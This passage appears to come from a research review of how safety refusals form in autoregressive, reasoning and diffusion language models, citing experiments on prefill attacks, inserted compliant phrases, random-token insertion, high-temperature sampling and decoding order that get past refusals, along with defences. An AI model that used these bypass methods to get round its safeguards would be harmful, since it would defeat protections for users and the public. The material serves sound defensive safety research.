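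In Qwen2.5-7B, "sorry" did not become the leading candidate for the next token until layer 22 or 23 of 28. The model refused 91 of 100 harmful requests, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I".

The first tokens still matter because sampling can override the prediction. Howard and colleagues raised the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and drew ten answers to each request that a model would normally refuse. For 14.5% to 38.2% of these requests, depending on the model, at least one of the ten answers was coherent and not a refusal. The prompt affects how likely a refusal is, and the first sampled tokens often determine whether the model refuses in a particular answer.

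Training can also move the influential tokens away from the very start of the output. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision such as COMPLY or REFUSE, and only then the reply. They measured the per-token KL divergence between the models before and after this training, with the same instructions in the prompt. The divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. When they dropped the decision line from the format, safety fell on every test. When they forced the decision to be REFUSE, the reply was safe every time, even before this training. The decision has a large effect even though it comes after the assessment, but the model still commits to it before writing any of the reply.

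### Where reasoning models decide

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, so the first token of the answer may come hundreds of tokens into generation. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) looked for the point where refusal is determined in four open models. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, they generated five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. They scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

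In all four models, scores varied less among answers from one reasoning chain than among all answers to the same request, so the outcome depended on the chain as well as the prompt. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003, which means the finished reasoning left almost no doubt about the outcome.

Yamaguchi and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model rewrite the rest ten times, to find where in the chain the decision was made. They tested two of the models on 32 requests each, choosing requests for which different chains led to different outcomes. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often settled the outcome. For a request about identity theft, one chain opened with the model "trying to figure out how someone might commit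 identity theft", and its continuations almost always complied. Another opened with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", and all 15 continuations refused.

In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome developed gradually over the whole chain of thought. GPT-OSS-20B learned to reason explicitly about safety rules, while DeepSeek documents no safety training for its distilled model. This may explain the contrast, but the two models also differ in size, so the cause is uncertain.

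Although the distilled model writes from left to right, it provides some evidence about whether position or order matters. On the selected requests, the decision whether to refuse often came in the first sentence the model generated, long before the first words of its answer. This fits an effect tied to what is generated first better than one tied to the opening of the answer. GPT-OSS-20B fits neither pattern well, which suggests that training can spread the decision out.

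A refusal can also fade at the end of the reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to follow the refusal signal through the reasoning of several partly aligned models. The signal dropped sharply at the final positions, where a fixed set of tokens closes the reasoning.

A decision may also start before the written chain of thought. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied how reasoning models decide whether to call an external tool. A probe could read the decision from the model's activations, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning. Changing the activations along the probe's direction reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The study did not cover refusals, so it only gives a reason to look for the same pattern in them.

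### Early steps in diffusion models

Wang and colleagues studied this question in the diffusion models LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. They describe these models as having shallow-step alignment, meaning their safety depends mainly on the tokens committed in the first denoising steps.

To locate refusals, they first recorded the denoising step and position at which "sorry" and "can't" were each most often the model's top prediction. Both words did so within the first 8% of steps and the first 2–8% of positions. In a 128-token answer, those positions are roughly the third to the tenth token, which is where the two words fall in "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that". Both models write approximately from left to right, so early steps and early positions largely coincide. The result therefore shows that refusals form early, but not whether step or position matters more.

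In the next experiment, Wang and colleagues intervened once in each answer to a mix of 100 ordinary harmful prompts and attacks, at step 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. If "sorry" or "can't" was the top prediction for any blank at that step, they committed the word to that blank and let generation continue. In the base models, committing the word very early lowered the rate of harmful answers, but doing so after about step 8 barely helped. In the tuned models, the rate returned to its usual level when they intervened around steps 16 to 32.

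This experiment can understate the effect of committing a refusal word late, because it changes an answer only if a refusal word is already the top prediction at some blank. As a harmful answer fills in, refusal words probably become less likely to be the top prediction at any remaining blank, so some late interventions may have failed because there was no refusal word to commit.

*DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by forcing the first token to be "Sorry" at step 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of 64 while LLaDA answered jailbreak prompts. Earlier insertion worked better, and an early "Sorry" reduced the harmful-answer rate by about 22.6 percentage points more than one inserted midway. The word and its position were the same each time, so the difference came from timing. An early "Sorry" can influence nearly the whole answer, whereas a late one is inserted after the model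 has already fixed some of the text that follows it.

### Refusal signals that never become text

Diffusion models usually show some sign of a refusal while generating an unsafe answer. Wang and colleagues listed refusal words for each model and checked whether any of them was ever the top prediction in the first 16 positions. They also recorded whether the model committed one, and for how many consecutive steps before that the refusal words kept a noticeable probability.

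| Answers | Refusal word was top prediction | Refusal word committed | Average persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 steps |
| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 98% | 21.3 steps |
| Dream, unsafe | 96% | 2% | 4.9 steps |
| Dream, safe | 100% | 100% | 18.8 steps |

The 98% figure is weak evidence that LLaDA's unsafe answers were nearly refusals, because the model predicts each of the 16 positions again at every step until it fills them, which gives a refusal word many chances to lead once. The word list is also broad. LLaDA's ten strongest refusal words include "but", "information" and "provide", which could easily appear in a helpful answer. Wang and colleagues removed words that were common in harmless answers, but they identified these words using programming tasks, which contain little ordinary prose. The commitment rate in safe answers is high almost by definition, since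 nearly all of them are stock refusals, so the difference in persistence is more informative.

A modified sampler gives a better idea of how many unsafe answers were close to refusing. It commits a refusal word if the signal stays strong for three consecutive steps, within the first eight steps and the first eight positions. On HarmBench, this lowered the harmful-answer rate by about a fifth for LLaDA, from 28.75% to 23.25%, and by almost half for Dream, from 10% to 5.25%. Against PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request, LLaDA's rate fell from 48% to 36%. The rule is conservative, allowing at most two such commitments per answer, but these gains are far smaller than the 98% figure might suggest.

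Autoregressive models can also have a refusal available and not choose it. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* cites earlier work in which the tokens that open a safety disclaimer often stayed among the top candidates during a successful attack. A diffusion model, however, can keep the refusal available at the same position for many steps before it commits to a token there.

### The case for middle tokens

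In *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) concluded that the middle of a diffusion model's answer matters more for safety than its beginning. For 100 harmful questions, they placed a phrase in LLaDA's blank answer at the 1st, 40th, 80th, 120th or 160th token. GPT-4.1 rated each finished answer from 1 to 5, and a score above 3 counted as harmful.

Phrases placed later in the response produced more harmful answers. After an agreeable opening, LLaDA often reverted to a refusal and soon stopped. When a phrase such as "The next step involves" was placed in the middle, it might begin with a refusal but then abandon it to fit the phrase ahead.

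An attacker who controls only the prompt can't easily put such a phrase in the middle of the response. Xie and colleagues searched for text that would make LLaDA produce a chosen phrase when added to the request. They succeeded 33% of the time for an agreeable phrase at the first token and 2% of the time for a procedural phrase at the thirtieth.

They attribute the difference to the order in which LLaDA writes. When it generated 128 tokens in 32 steps, the average position of the newly filled tokens rose almost linearly for both harmless and harmful prompts. Dream and MMaDA, another diffusion model, also wrote mostly from left to right. These averages describe the whole answer, so they are compatible with the much looser order that Xue and colleagues found among neighbouring tokens.

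Xie and colleagues built a defence on this idea by training LLaDA to produce a refusal somewhere between the 20th and 60th tokens, followed by a token that ends the answer. Against TAP, an automated attack, the original model gave harmful answers 79.1% of the time. The same training lowered this to 29.6% when aimed at the opening and to 4.5% when aimed at the middle. When the team redirected TAP and two other attacks at the middle of the answer, the model trained there still gave harmful answers about 5% of the time or less.

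The defence works well, but its success doesn't show that LLaDA normally decides in the middle of a reply whether to refuse. The ending token cuts a harmful answer short whether or not the model has decided to refuse. The paper also reports that replies became incoherent after a refusal appeared in the middle, and a judge of harmfulness would count such replies as safe.

Aligning middle tokens can also work in autoregressive models. Qi and colleagues did almost exactly this when they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse after up to 100 harmful tokens, and it greatly reduced the harm from bad openings. Their result counts against Xie and colleagues' argument that the approach makes little sense in an autoregressive model because the opening determines what follows.

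### Comparing the experiments

Four experiments on LLaDA bear on the disagreement:

| Experiment | When the text enters | Where it goes | Wording | Strongest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, phrases | Before step 1 | Five places, from the start to three quarters through | Same phrase everywhere | At the start |
| Xie and colleagues, phrases | Before step 1 | 1st to 160th token | Agreement at the start, instructions later | Late in the answer |
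| Wang and colleagues, single words | Steps 1 to 64 | Any blank where a refusal word already leads | "sorry" or "can't" | In the earliest steps |
| Li and colleagues, single word | Steps 1 to 32 | First token | "Sorry" | In the earliest steps |

The two phrase experiments support opposite conclusions. Both place the text before the first step, so timing is constant and only position should vary. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a compliant phrase did the most damage at the start of the answer and less, but still some, further in.

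Wording is the most likely reason for the difference. Wang and colleagues used "Sure, here are the following steps:" at every position. Xie and colleagues used phrases like "Sure, I can assist you" at the first token and phrases like "The next step involves" later on. A model can easily follow "Sure, I can assist you" with a refusal or a harmless alternative. "The next step involves" implies that the instructions have already begun, so a model filling in the text before it has to write something that leads up to it. Xie and colleagues therefore changed the meaning of the phrase along with its position. The two studies also used different questions, judges and answer lengths. To isolate position, researchers could test both kinds of phrase at both positions with the same judge.

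The results are compatible even though the conclusions conflict. Xie and colleagues showed that text in the middle of an answer can pull a diffusion model toward harmful instructions, and the phrase experiment by Wang and colleagues is consistent with this. Comparing different phrases doesn't establish the further claim that the middle matters more than the beginning, and the experiment with a constant phrase is evidence against it.

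Neither phrase experiment shows what happens in ordinary generation, where the model usually commits to its opening while the middle is still blank. A phrase placed in the middle before step 1 is fixed before the model generates any tokens. Its influence on the rest of the answer is therefore what we would expect if the effect depends on the order in which tokens are committed rather than their position.

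### Which part depends on position and which on order

The effect of an early commitment depends on the order of generation. Li and colleagues kept the word "Sorry" at a fixed position and found that it worked better the earlier it appeared during generation. Wang and colleagues' results also suggest this, although their single-word experiment may exaggerate how much the effect weakens when the word appears later.

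On present evidence, the opening words of an answer have extra influence because of their position. When Wang and colleagues varied the position of a phrase but kept its wording and timing fixed, it had the largest effect at the start of the answer. This effect need not come from left-to-right generation, since LLaDA may have learned it from training on refusals that nearly all open with the same apology.

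Qi and colleagues found that the KL divergence between tuned and base models is concentrated in the first tokens, but no one has tested this in diffusion models. Wang and colleagues compared the token probabilities of tuned and base diffusion models to find refusal words, but only within the first eight steps and eight positions. Repeating the comparison for every step and position would show whether safety training changes a diffusion model mainly in its early steps, its early positions or both. The comparison should include a sampler that fills the opening last, so that the effects of early steps and early positions can be separated.

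## Why safety training changes the start of an answer most

Several papers try to explain why safety training changes the first few tokens of an autoregressive model's answers far more than the later ones. If left-to-right generation causes this pattern, it should move or disappear when a diffusion model generates tokens in a different order. But a diffusion model trained on the same examples may still show the pattern if the examples cause it.

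### Predictable tokens give a weak training signal

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, by Lyu, Jia and colleagues, attributes the pattern to a left-to-right model's tendency to continue a text the way it began. After "I cannot fulfill your", a base model can predict the next word without any safety training. Safety training therefore has little to correct at that point and mostly changes the model's predictions for the words that start the refusal.

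At each position, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, minimises −log p, where p is the probability of the correct next token. The gradient of this loss determines how far training pushes each logit, and for the correct token's logit its size is 1 − p. The push is therefore 0.5 when p is 0.5, but only 0.01 when p is 0.99.

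Lyu and colleagues define autoregressive consistency as an extreme form of predictability. A base model has it on a set of answers if, for every answer y and every ε > 0, there is a position c such that

p(yₖ | request, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) > 1 − ε for every k > c.

The model eventually becomes almost certain of each next token. Real answers are finite, so the condition is informative only if c comes early in the answer.

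The proof starts with the softmax Jacobian, a table A that records how much each probability changes when each logit changes. Its diagonal entries are pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and the others are −pᵢpⱼ. All eigenvalues of A lie between 0 and 1, so the sum of their squares is at most their plain sum, which is 1 − Σpᵢ². The sum of the squared entries of A therefore satisfies

‖A‖² ≤ 1 − Σpᵢ² ≤ 1 − p² < 2ε.

When the model is nearly certain of the next token, even a large change in the logits barely changes the probabilities. If C caps how strongly the logits respond to the network's weights, the probabilities at a late position respond to the weights by less than C√(2ε). The fine-tuning gradient uses the derivative of log p, which is the derivative of the token's probability p divided by p. Since p is at least 1 − ε at late positions, each late token contributes at most C√(2ε)/(1 − ε) to the gradient.

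The same limit applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. In safety training, each pair is a refusal and a harmful answer. The DPO gradient is a weighted difference between the token gradients of the two answers, so the terms for later tokens are small if both answers have become predictable by then.

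Finally, induction extends the result from one training step to many. Each step changes the probabilities of the late tokens only slightly, so those tokens remain nearly certain and the next step also changes their probabilities only slightly. If the total change to the weights is small enough, the late probabilities stay within a chosen tolerance of the base model's.

### What the measured probabilities allow

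The theorem assumes much higher next-token probabilities than Lyu and colleagues measured in the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of answer, the average next-token probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. They describe this as a "soft" analogue of their assumption rather than a verification of it.

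The table compares the theorem's limit with a direct calculation, with C set to 1 and ε to 1 − p. The third column gives the largest possible gradient over all the logits together, √2(1 − p).

| Probability of correct token | Push on its logit | Largest possible gradient | Theorem's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.14 |

The theorem understates the effect for nearly certain tokens, since the true gradient is at least ten times smaller than its limit. At a probability of 0.5, the theorem doesn't explain the effect, because the bound on ‖A‖² is 1, which every softmax meets however uncertain the model is. To keep late probabilities within 0.1 of the base model's, the total change to the weights must also be less than a third as large at ε = 0.5 as at ε = 0.01. A change that small would also keep the first tokens' probabilities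 within 0.1 of the base model's, if they are equally smooth, but real safety training changes them dramatically.

The formula 1 − p still predicts some concentration at the start of the answer. Suppose the base model gives each of the first three tokens of a refusal a probability of 0.05 and each of the next 97 a probability of 0.5. The push on each early token is then 0.95, about twice the push on each late one, but there are so many late tokens that their pushes total 48.5, compared with 2.85 for the early ones. If the late probabilities were 0.99, the late total would be only 0.97, about a third of the early total. These totals are only a rough guide, because gradients can point in different directions and cancel.

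A twofold difference per token might still matter. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared aligned and base versions of Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests and found that the KL divergence between them fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at late ones. For small changes, this divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits, so halving the push from training could reduce it about fourfold. But safety training isn't a small change, so this shows only that the weaker version of the argument is plausible.

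When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers, they measured the loss and gradient at each token position and found that both were much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. This confirms that unexpected tokens receive the largest corrections. But the experiment removed safety training from a model whose safety was already concentrated at the start of its answers, so it can't show how that concentration arose.

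Bach and colleagues also attribute this to left-to-right training, but for a different reason. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters that handle them receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while a late token mainly affects its own term. This asymmetry exists whenever a left-to-right model trains on text, including text that teaches it to refuse late in an answer, so the asymmetry alone can't confine safety to the opening.

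### Where the outcome is decided

Lyu and colleagues defend their figure of 0.5 by pointing out that a sentence can often continue in many equivalent ways. After "I cannot fulfill your", a model might split its probability between "request" and "demand" without being any less likely to refuse. Supervised fine-tuning still pushes the model toward the exact word in the example, but this affects how it words the refusal rather than whether it refuses.

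Reinforcement learning treats the two words alike if they lead to equally safe answers. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) builds a second explanation on this fact. It analyses training that minimises the expected harm of complete answers plus a penalty for moving away from the base model. Let hₖ be the expected harm over the model's possible continuations of the first k tokens. The training signal at position k depends on how much the choice of that token changes hₖ. If the first few tokens settle whether an answer is harmful, the signal at every later token is exactly zero, however unpredictable those tokens are.

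Suppose a model begins 30% of its answers to a harmful request with "Sure" and 70% with "I", where 95% of the "Sure" answers turn out harmful but only 2% of the "I" answers do. Scoring each answer 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, the variance of the score is about 0.21. Young shows that this variance is the sum of one contribution from each position. The first token contributes

0.3 × 0.7 × (0.95 − 0.02)² ≈ 0.18,

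or 87% of the total. All later tokens share the remaining 13%. For weak training, the KL divergence from the base model at each position is at most proportional to that position's contribution, which would give the curve its familiar shape.

This explanation doesn't depend on tokens being near-certain, but it has limits of its own. The KL divergence result assumes that each position has separate parameters. A real network uses the same weights at every position, so training on the first token can also change later ones. The analysis also assumes where in the answer harm is decided, rather than deriving it. If a base model nearly always continues as it began, the opening determines whether the answer is harmful, but a model that often changed course halfway would receive a training signal there too.

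Young proposes an extra penalty that would create a training signal at every position. It applies when a model is given the start of a harmful answer and is unlikely to continue with a word such as "Sorry". Once the harm is decided, the optimal model adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of such a word. If the base model would produce one 2% of the time, adding 4 raises that to 53%. The penalty can mathematically shrink with distance from the start. If it shrank by 5% per token, it would raise the rate at the twentieth token only to about 8%.

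### What the refusal examples contain

A simpler explanation is that safety data teaches models to refuse only at the start of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues point out that people who write example answers are unlikely to begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning rarely adds such examples, because it scores answers the model generates. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

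Changing the opening is also enough to satisfy the usual training objective. The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. If training reduces the first token's probability to zero, the whole answer's probability is zero, even if the model would always complete the answer when given that token.

The stock phrases make this shortcut easier. When nearly every refusal begins with "I cannot" or "I apologize", a model can learn a few words that suit almost any harmful request. The pattern may also extend beyond safety. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by a separate team (Qi, Qiu and colleagues), found that the early tokens often contain most of what distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones.

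*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested how stock phrases affect a different problem, the refusal of harmless requests that look dangerous. It replaced one standard refusal sentence in the training data with 15 varied ones and left the accompanying explanations unchanged. The trained models then answered more of the harmless requests, although models trained on the explanations alone did better still. The wording of refusals therefore affects what a model learns. However, if the varied refusals all come at the start of an answer, a model would still learn to refuse there, so variety alone might not spread the change over the rest of the answer.

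The data explanation and the gradient explanation partly overlap, because both the training examples and the order of generation affect how predictable a late token is. If every refusal continues with the same few sentences, the base model can predict them and training changes little. Longer and more specific answers leave more to learn at later positions.

### Left-to-right models that change later in the answer

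In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained base models on answers that distinguish safe from unsafe readings of a sensitive request, respond to the safe reading, explain the risks of the unsafe one and end with a caution. They mixed these answers with about nine times as much general instruction data. They then measured the trained models' KL divergence from the base models on 1,000 refusals. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the divergence stayed high beyond the first five tokens, well above that of the official chat versions. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was highest at the start but remained above that of the official chat version afterwards.

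This is evidence against a general rule that supervised fine-tuning doesn't change the late tokens of refusals. It doesn't contradict the theorem, whose assumption of near-certainty probably fails for such varied answers. It also doesn't show that the models became safer at those positions, since a high divergence could reflect a new style of writing.

The recovery examples of Qi, Panda and colleagues, described above, in which a refusal interrupts harmful instructions, give clearer evidence about safety. Training an ordinary left-to-right model on them extended the effect of safety training to later tokens, and the model's win rate on a general test of helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

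The change from safety training can also concentrate around a later decision instead of at the first token. Ma and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train their models to decide before replying, and the change peaked near the decision. The decision came late only because the prompt required an assessment first. In one version, the reward depended almost entirely on whether the decision was correct. Young's analysis predicts the peak in that version because tokens after the decision could hardly affect the reward. With the same prompt, that version raised Llama-3.1-8B's average share of safe answers under multi-turn attacks from 66.3% without the extra training to 90.4%.

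Bach and colleagues found that ordinary safety training also has a usable effect at later positions. As Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated text, they lowered the logit of every token that the base model favoured more than the safety-trained model did, in proportion to the difference. Attacks that started the answer with four harmful tokens then succeeded 0.2% of the time instead of 47.5%. The method can only amplify differences between the two models, so some useful difference must already exist after a harmful opening. The KL divergence from the base model rose to about 10 at early positions and 6 at late ones, but the method was bound to increase it because it pushes the probabilities away from the base model's.

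The method that spreads its changes most evenly across an answer abandons left-to-right generation. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Simple Energy Adaptation (SEA), which starts from the logits of an autoregressive model's complete answer and adjusts all positions together over many rounds. A reward model that scores safety guides the adjustments, while a second term keeps the text likely under the original model. For one harmful request, the KL divergence between the original and adjusted answers was around 5 for most positions and close to 8 near the end.

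SEA shows that a network trained from left to right can support safety changes throughout an answer. The detailed curve comes from a single request, but across 50 others, words such as "cannot" and "illegal" gained probability at all positions. SEA changes no weights and revises the whole answer at once, so it is not an example of left-to-right safety training with evenly spread effects.

### Whether the argument carries over to masked diffusion

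The theorem covers only autoregressive models, so extending it to masked diffusion is an inference. Part of the proof carries over directly: a masked diffusion model also applies a softmax at each blank, and the push on the correct token's logit is again 1 − p. But the condition that makes a token predictable changes. A late token in a left-to-right model is predictable because the model can see everything before it, while a diffusion model can predict a token anywhere in the answer once enough of the other tokens are visible.

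The refusal "I cannot help with that" illustrates the difference. Suppose that the probability of the correct word depends only on how many of the other four words are visible:

| Visible words | Probability of correct word | Push on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Predictions made with at most one word of the answer visible account for 89% of the total push. In left-to-right training, these are always the predictions of the first two words, "I" and "cannot". Masked diffusion training predicts the words in random order, so each of the five words receives a fifth of the push, but 89% still goes to predictions made with at most one word visible.

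A diffusion model also works from a nearly blank answer in its first denoising steps. If the inference is right, safety training should mainly change which tokens it commits to in those steps, wherever they appear in the answer. This would help explain shallow-step alignment, and it would mean that the concentration depends on the order in which tokens are generated. It would not explain the extra influence of the opening words in LLaDA's answers, which may come from the stock apologies in its training data.

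Real text is less regular than the example because some words reveal much more than others. Seeing "cannot" makes the rest of a refusal easy to guess, while seeing "with" barely helps. Samplers that favour confident predictions complicate this further.

Young's analysis may extend more easily. It tracks how expected harm changes as each token becomes known, and the same method works if the tokens become known in another order. Under reinforcement learning, the training signal should then be strongest at the tokens that settle whether the answer is harmful. This is also an inference, because the published proof assumes left-to-right generation.

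Diffusion models have the same gap in their training data. When a diffusion model learns from ordinary refusals, the visible words in each example all come from a refusal. So it never learns to fill the blanks around a fragment of harmful instructions with a refusal, just as an autoregressive model never learns to refuse after such a fragment.

Researchers could test the gradient argument on LLaDA's base model without further training. They would hide different sets of words in a collection of refusals and record 1 − p for each hidden word, where p is the probability the model gives that word. If 1 − p falls as more words become visible, at about the same rate in every position, the training signal depends on the order in which words are revealed. If it stays higher for the opening words no matter how many other words are visible, the signal also depends on position.

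## Refusals that depend on text already in the answer

Safety training rarely shows a model how to refuse when its answer has already begun harmfully, so the model may carry on. Researchers measure this with a prefill, which is text they supply as part of the answer. An autoregressive model can only continue from a prefill, so the text always comes at the start. In a diffusion model, researchers can put the text anywhere, and the sampler can fill in the rest in any order. Experiments on diffusion models can therefore show whether the start of an answer is special or whether text already in place anywhere affects the rest.

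### Begun answers in left-to-right models

Aligned left-to-right models refuse less often once their answer has begun to comply. Qi and colleagues measured this in Llama-2-7B-Chat. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) started five models' answers with the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer and found that they gave harmful answers 49.6% of the time on average. The paper's safety training lowered the average to 21.7%, but Llama-3-8B still gave harmful answers more than 83% of the time.

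Refusals might depend on text already in the answer because that text disables a safety mechanism inside the model, or because the model just continues the text it has, as any language model does. Base models can help separate these explanations because they have no safety training to disable.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) ran this test on base versions of Qwen2.5. With a prefill, the 1.5-billion-parameter model produced harmful content 64% of the time. Blocking part of the model's attention to the prefill cut this to 25%, while a matched control intervention left it at 64%. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, blocking cut the rate from 68% to 30%, while the rate under the control was 66%. The paper concludes that dependence on the prefill is ordinary conditioning on earlier text. In the tuned 7-billion-parameter model, blocking attention to the prefill removed the harmful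 content but did not reliably restore the refusal.

If ordinary conditioning is the cause, the effect should not require left-to-right generation. A masked diffusion model also bases each prediction on the unmasked tokens, including those to the right of the position it is predicting.

### The same phrase in five places

Wang and colleagues tested this on LLaDA and Dream with the phrase experiment mentioned earlier. They put a fixed phrase, either compliant or a refusal, into a blank 128-token answer before the first denoising step and varied only its position. The table gives harmful-answer rates on StrongREJECT, in percent, for the tuned models with the compliant phrase and the base models with the refusal.

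| Model and phrase | No phrase | 1st token | 16th | 32nd | 64th | 96th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, tuned, compliant | 1.3 | 93.9 | 71.9 | 51.1 | 38.3 | 29.7 |
| Dream, tuned, compliant | 1.9 | 74.1 | 31.6 | 20.4 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| LLaDA, base, refusal | 86.3 | 7.7 | 16.6 | 35.1 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Dream, base, refusal | 66.5 | 10.9 | 24.6 | 35.8 | 48.6 | 60.4 |

LLaDA was not trained from left to right, yet starting its answer with a compliant phrase raises its rate of harmful answers from 1.3% to 93.9%. Sensitivity to text already in the answer is therefore not specific to autoregressive models. Placing the phrase three quarters of the way through the answer, where no autoregressive prefill can put it, raises the rate to 29.7%.

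The base models show the reverse effect. Starting the answer with a refusal lowers base LLaDA's rate from 86.3% to 7.7%, much as an apologetic opening did for base Llama-2-7B. Neither base model has had safety training, which supports the explanation based on ordinary conditioning.

In all four rows, the phrase has its largest effect at the start, perhaps partly because more of the answer is left to fill after it. In an example that Wang and colleagues print, tuned LLaDA or Dream opens with a refusal and gives harmful content only after the compliant phrase. If the phrase mainly affects the text that follows it, then starting it at the 96th token leaves at most 33 tokens for it to affect, including its own. A refusal placed that late also leaves room for 95 tokens of harmful text before it. A fairer comparison would leave the same amount of blank text after the phrase at every position.

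The effect fades much faster in Dream than in LLaDA. Moving the compliant phrase from the start to the 96th token leaves 31% of its effect in tuned LLaDA but only 4% in tuned Dream. In the base models, the same move leaves 57% of the refusal phrase's effect in LLaDA and 11% in Dream. Differences in safety training cannot explain the gap between the base models. Dream's origin might, because it was built from an autoregressive model that could only use text to the left, and it may still rely more on what comes before a blank than on what comes after it. The two models also learned from different data, so this is only a plausible explanation.

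### Single tokens at random positions

Text can have an effect even when it is much shorter than a whole phrase and lacks a phrase's clear meaning. Yamabe and Sakuma (2025), in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, took tokens from a harmful answer, placed them at random positions in an otherwise blank answer of 128 tokens, and let the model fill in the rest. They used the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and had GPT-4o judge the answers.

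A single randomly placed token raised LLaDA's harmful-answer rate from 2% to an average of 17.3% over three runs, and to 21% in the highlighted measurement. Tokens that landed in the answer's opening cannot account for most of this increase. A token has only a 6% chance of landing in the first eight positions, so even if every one that did had produced a harmful answer, that would explain about 6 of the 15 or more percentage points.

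The rate rose quickly with more tokens, reaching 44.0% with 4, 68.7% with 8 and 88.7% with 16, which is only an eighth of the answer. Yamabe and Sakuma describe this as a stronger effect at later denoising steps, because they inserted as many tokens as the model would normally have committed by a given step. Later steps therefore had more inserted text, so the result does not conflict with the finding that one word has more influence when the model commits it early.

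Li and colleagues call this influence denoising-path dependence. Once the sampler fixes a token, every later prediction depends on it. In their tests on LLaDA, a compliant opening raised the rate of harmful answers to plainly harmful requests by 76.9 percentage points, and a one-word apology lowered the rate for disguised requests by 24.3 points.

### Changing the order and keeping the weights

Wang and colleagues fixed when the phrase entered the answer, but not the order in which the model filled in the rest. LLaDA and Dream usually write roughly from left to right, so the blanks after an opening phrase are among the first they fill. An opening phrase might therefore have a strong effect because of its position or because it is next to where generation starts. Having the same model fill the blanks in a different order can help distinguish these explanations.

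*TrustLDM* (Mo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5, LLaDA-MoE and Dream in six decoding orders. LLaDA 1.5 is LLaDA with further reinforcement learning, and LLaDA-MoE is a separately trained relative that uses only part of its network for each token. Three orders were left to right, right to left and random. The other three filled the most certain blanks first, measuring certainty by low entropy, by the probability of the most likely token, or by that token's lead in probability over the runner-up. Every order filled in one token per step, so differences in parallel generation could not affect the comparison.

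Mo and colleagues had each model fill in a blank answer of 256 tokens, with text supplied either after the blanks or both before and after them. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the results were harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful results for 50 requests from AdvBench, averaged over the four models, with the shorter of two versions of the supplied text. The last column divides the rise by the gap between the starting rate and 100%, because an order with a high starting rate has less room to rise.

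| Decoding order | No added text | Text after | Text before and after | Rise from text before | Share of possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 2 | 40 | 90 | 50 | 83 |
| Largest lead first | 2 | 35 | 76 | 41 | 63 |
| Lowest entropy first | 2 | 41 | 81 | 40 | 68 |
| Highest probability first | 2 | 37 | 75 | 38 | 60 |
| Random | 1 | 41 | 63 | 22 | 37 |
| Right to left | 0 | 54 | 69 | 15 | 33 |

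Without added text, the models' refusals persisted in every generation order, even right-to-left, for which their developers had probably never prepared them.

Adding text before the answer raises the rate by 50 points when the model writes from left to right but by only 15 when it writes from right to left. The two rises would be similar if the opening mattered only because of its position in the text. The smaller rise fits the explanation that influence follows the order of generation, because a model writing from right to left fills the blanks next to the added text last. Text after the answer should then matter more in right-to-left writing, and it does, raising the rate to 54% compared with 40% for left to right.

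The evidence is stronger for the 35-point gap between the two rises than for the 14-point gap for text after the answer. If the answers are treated as independent, the 35-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points. The result repeats on JailbreakBench, where the rises across 100 requests were 41 points left to right, 25 in random order and 14 right to left. The 14-point gap has a margin of about 10 points. On JailbreakBench, it shrinks to 5 points with a margin of about 7, and with the longer version of the supplied text it almost disappears on both sets.

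All four models show the smallest rise on the AdvBench requests when they write from right to left:

| Model | Left to right | Random | Right to left |
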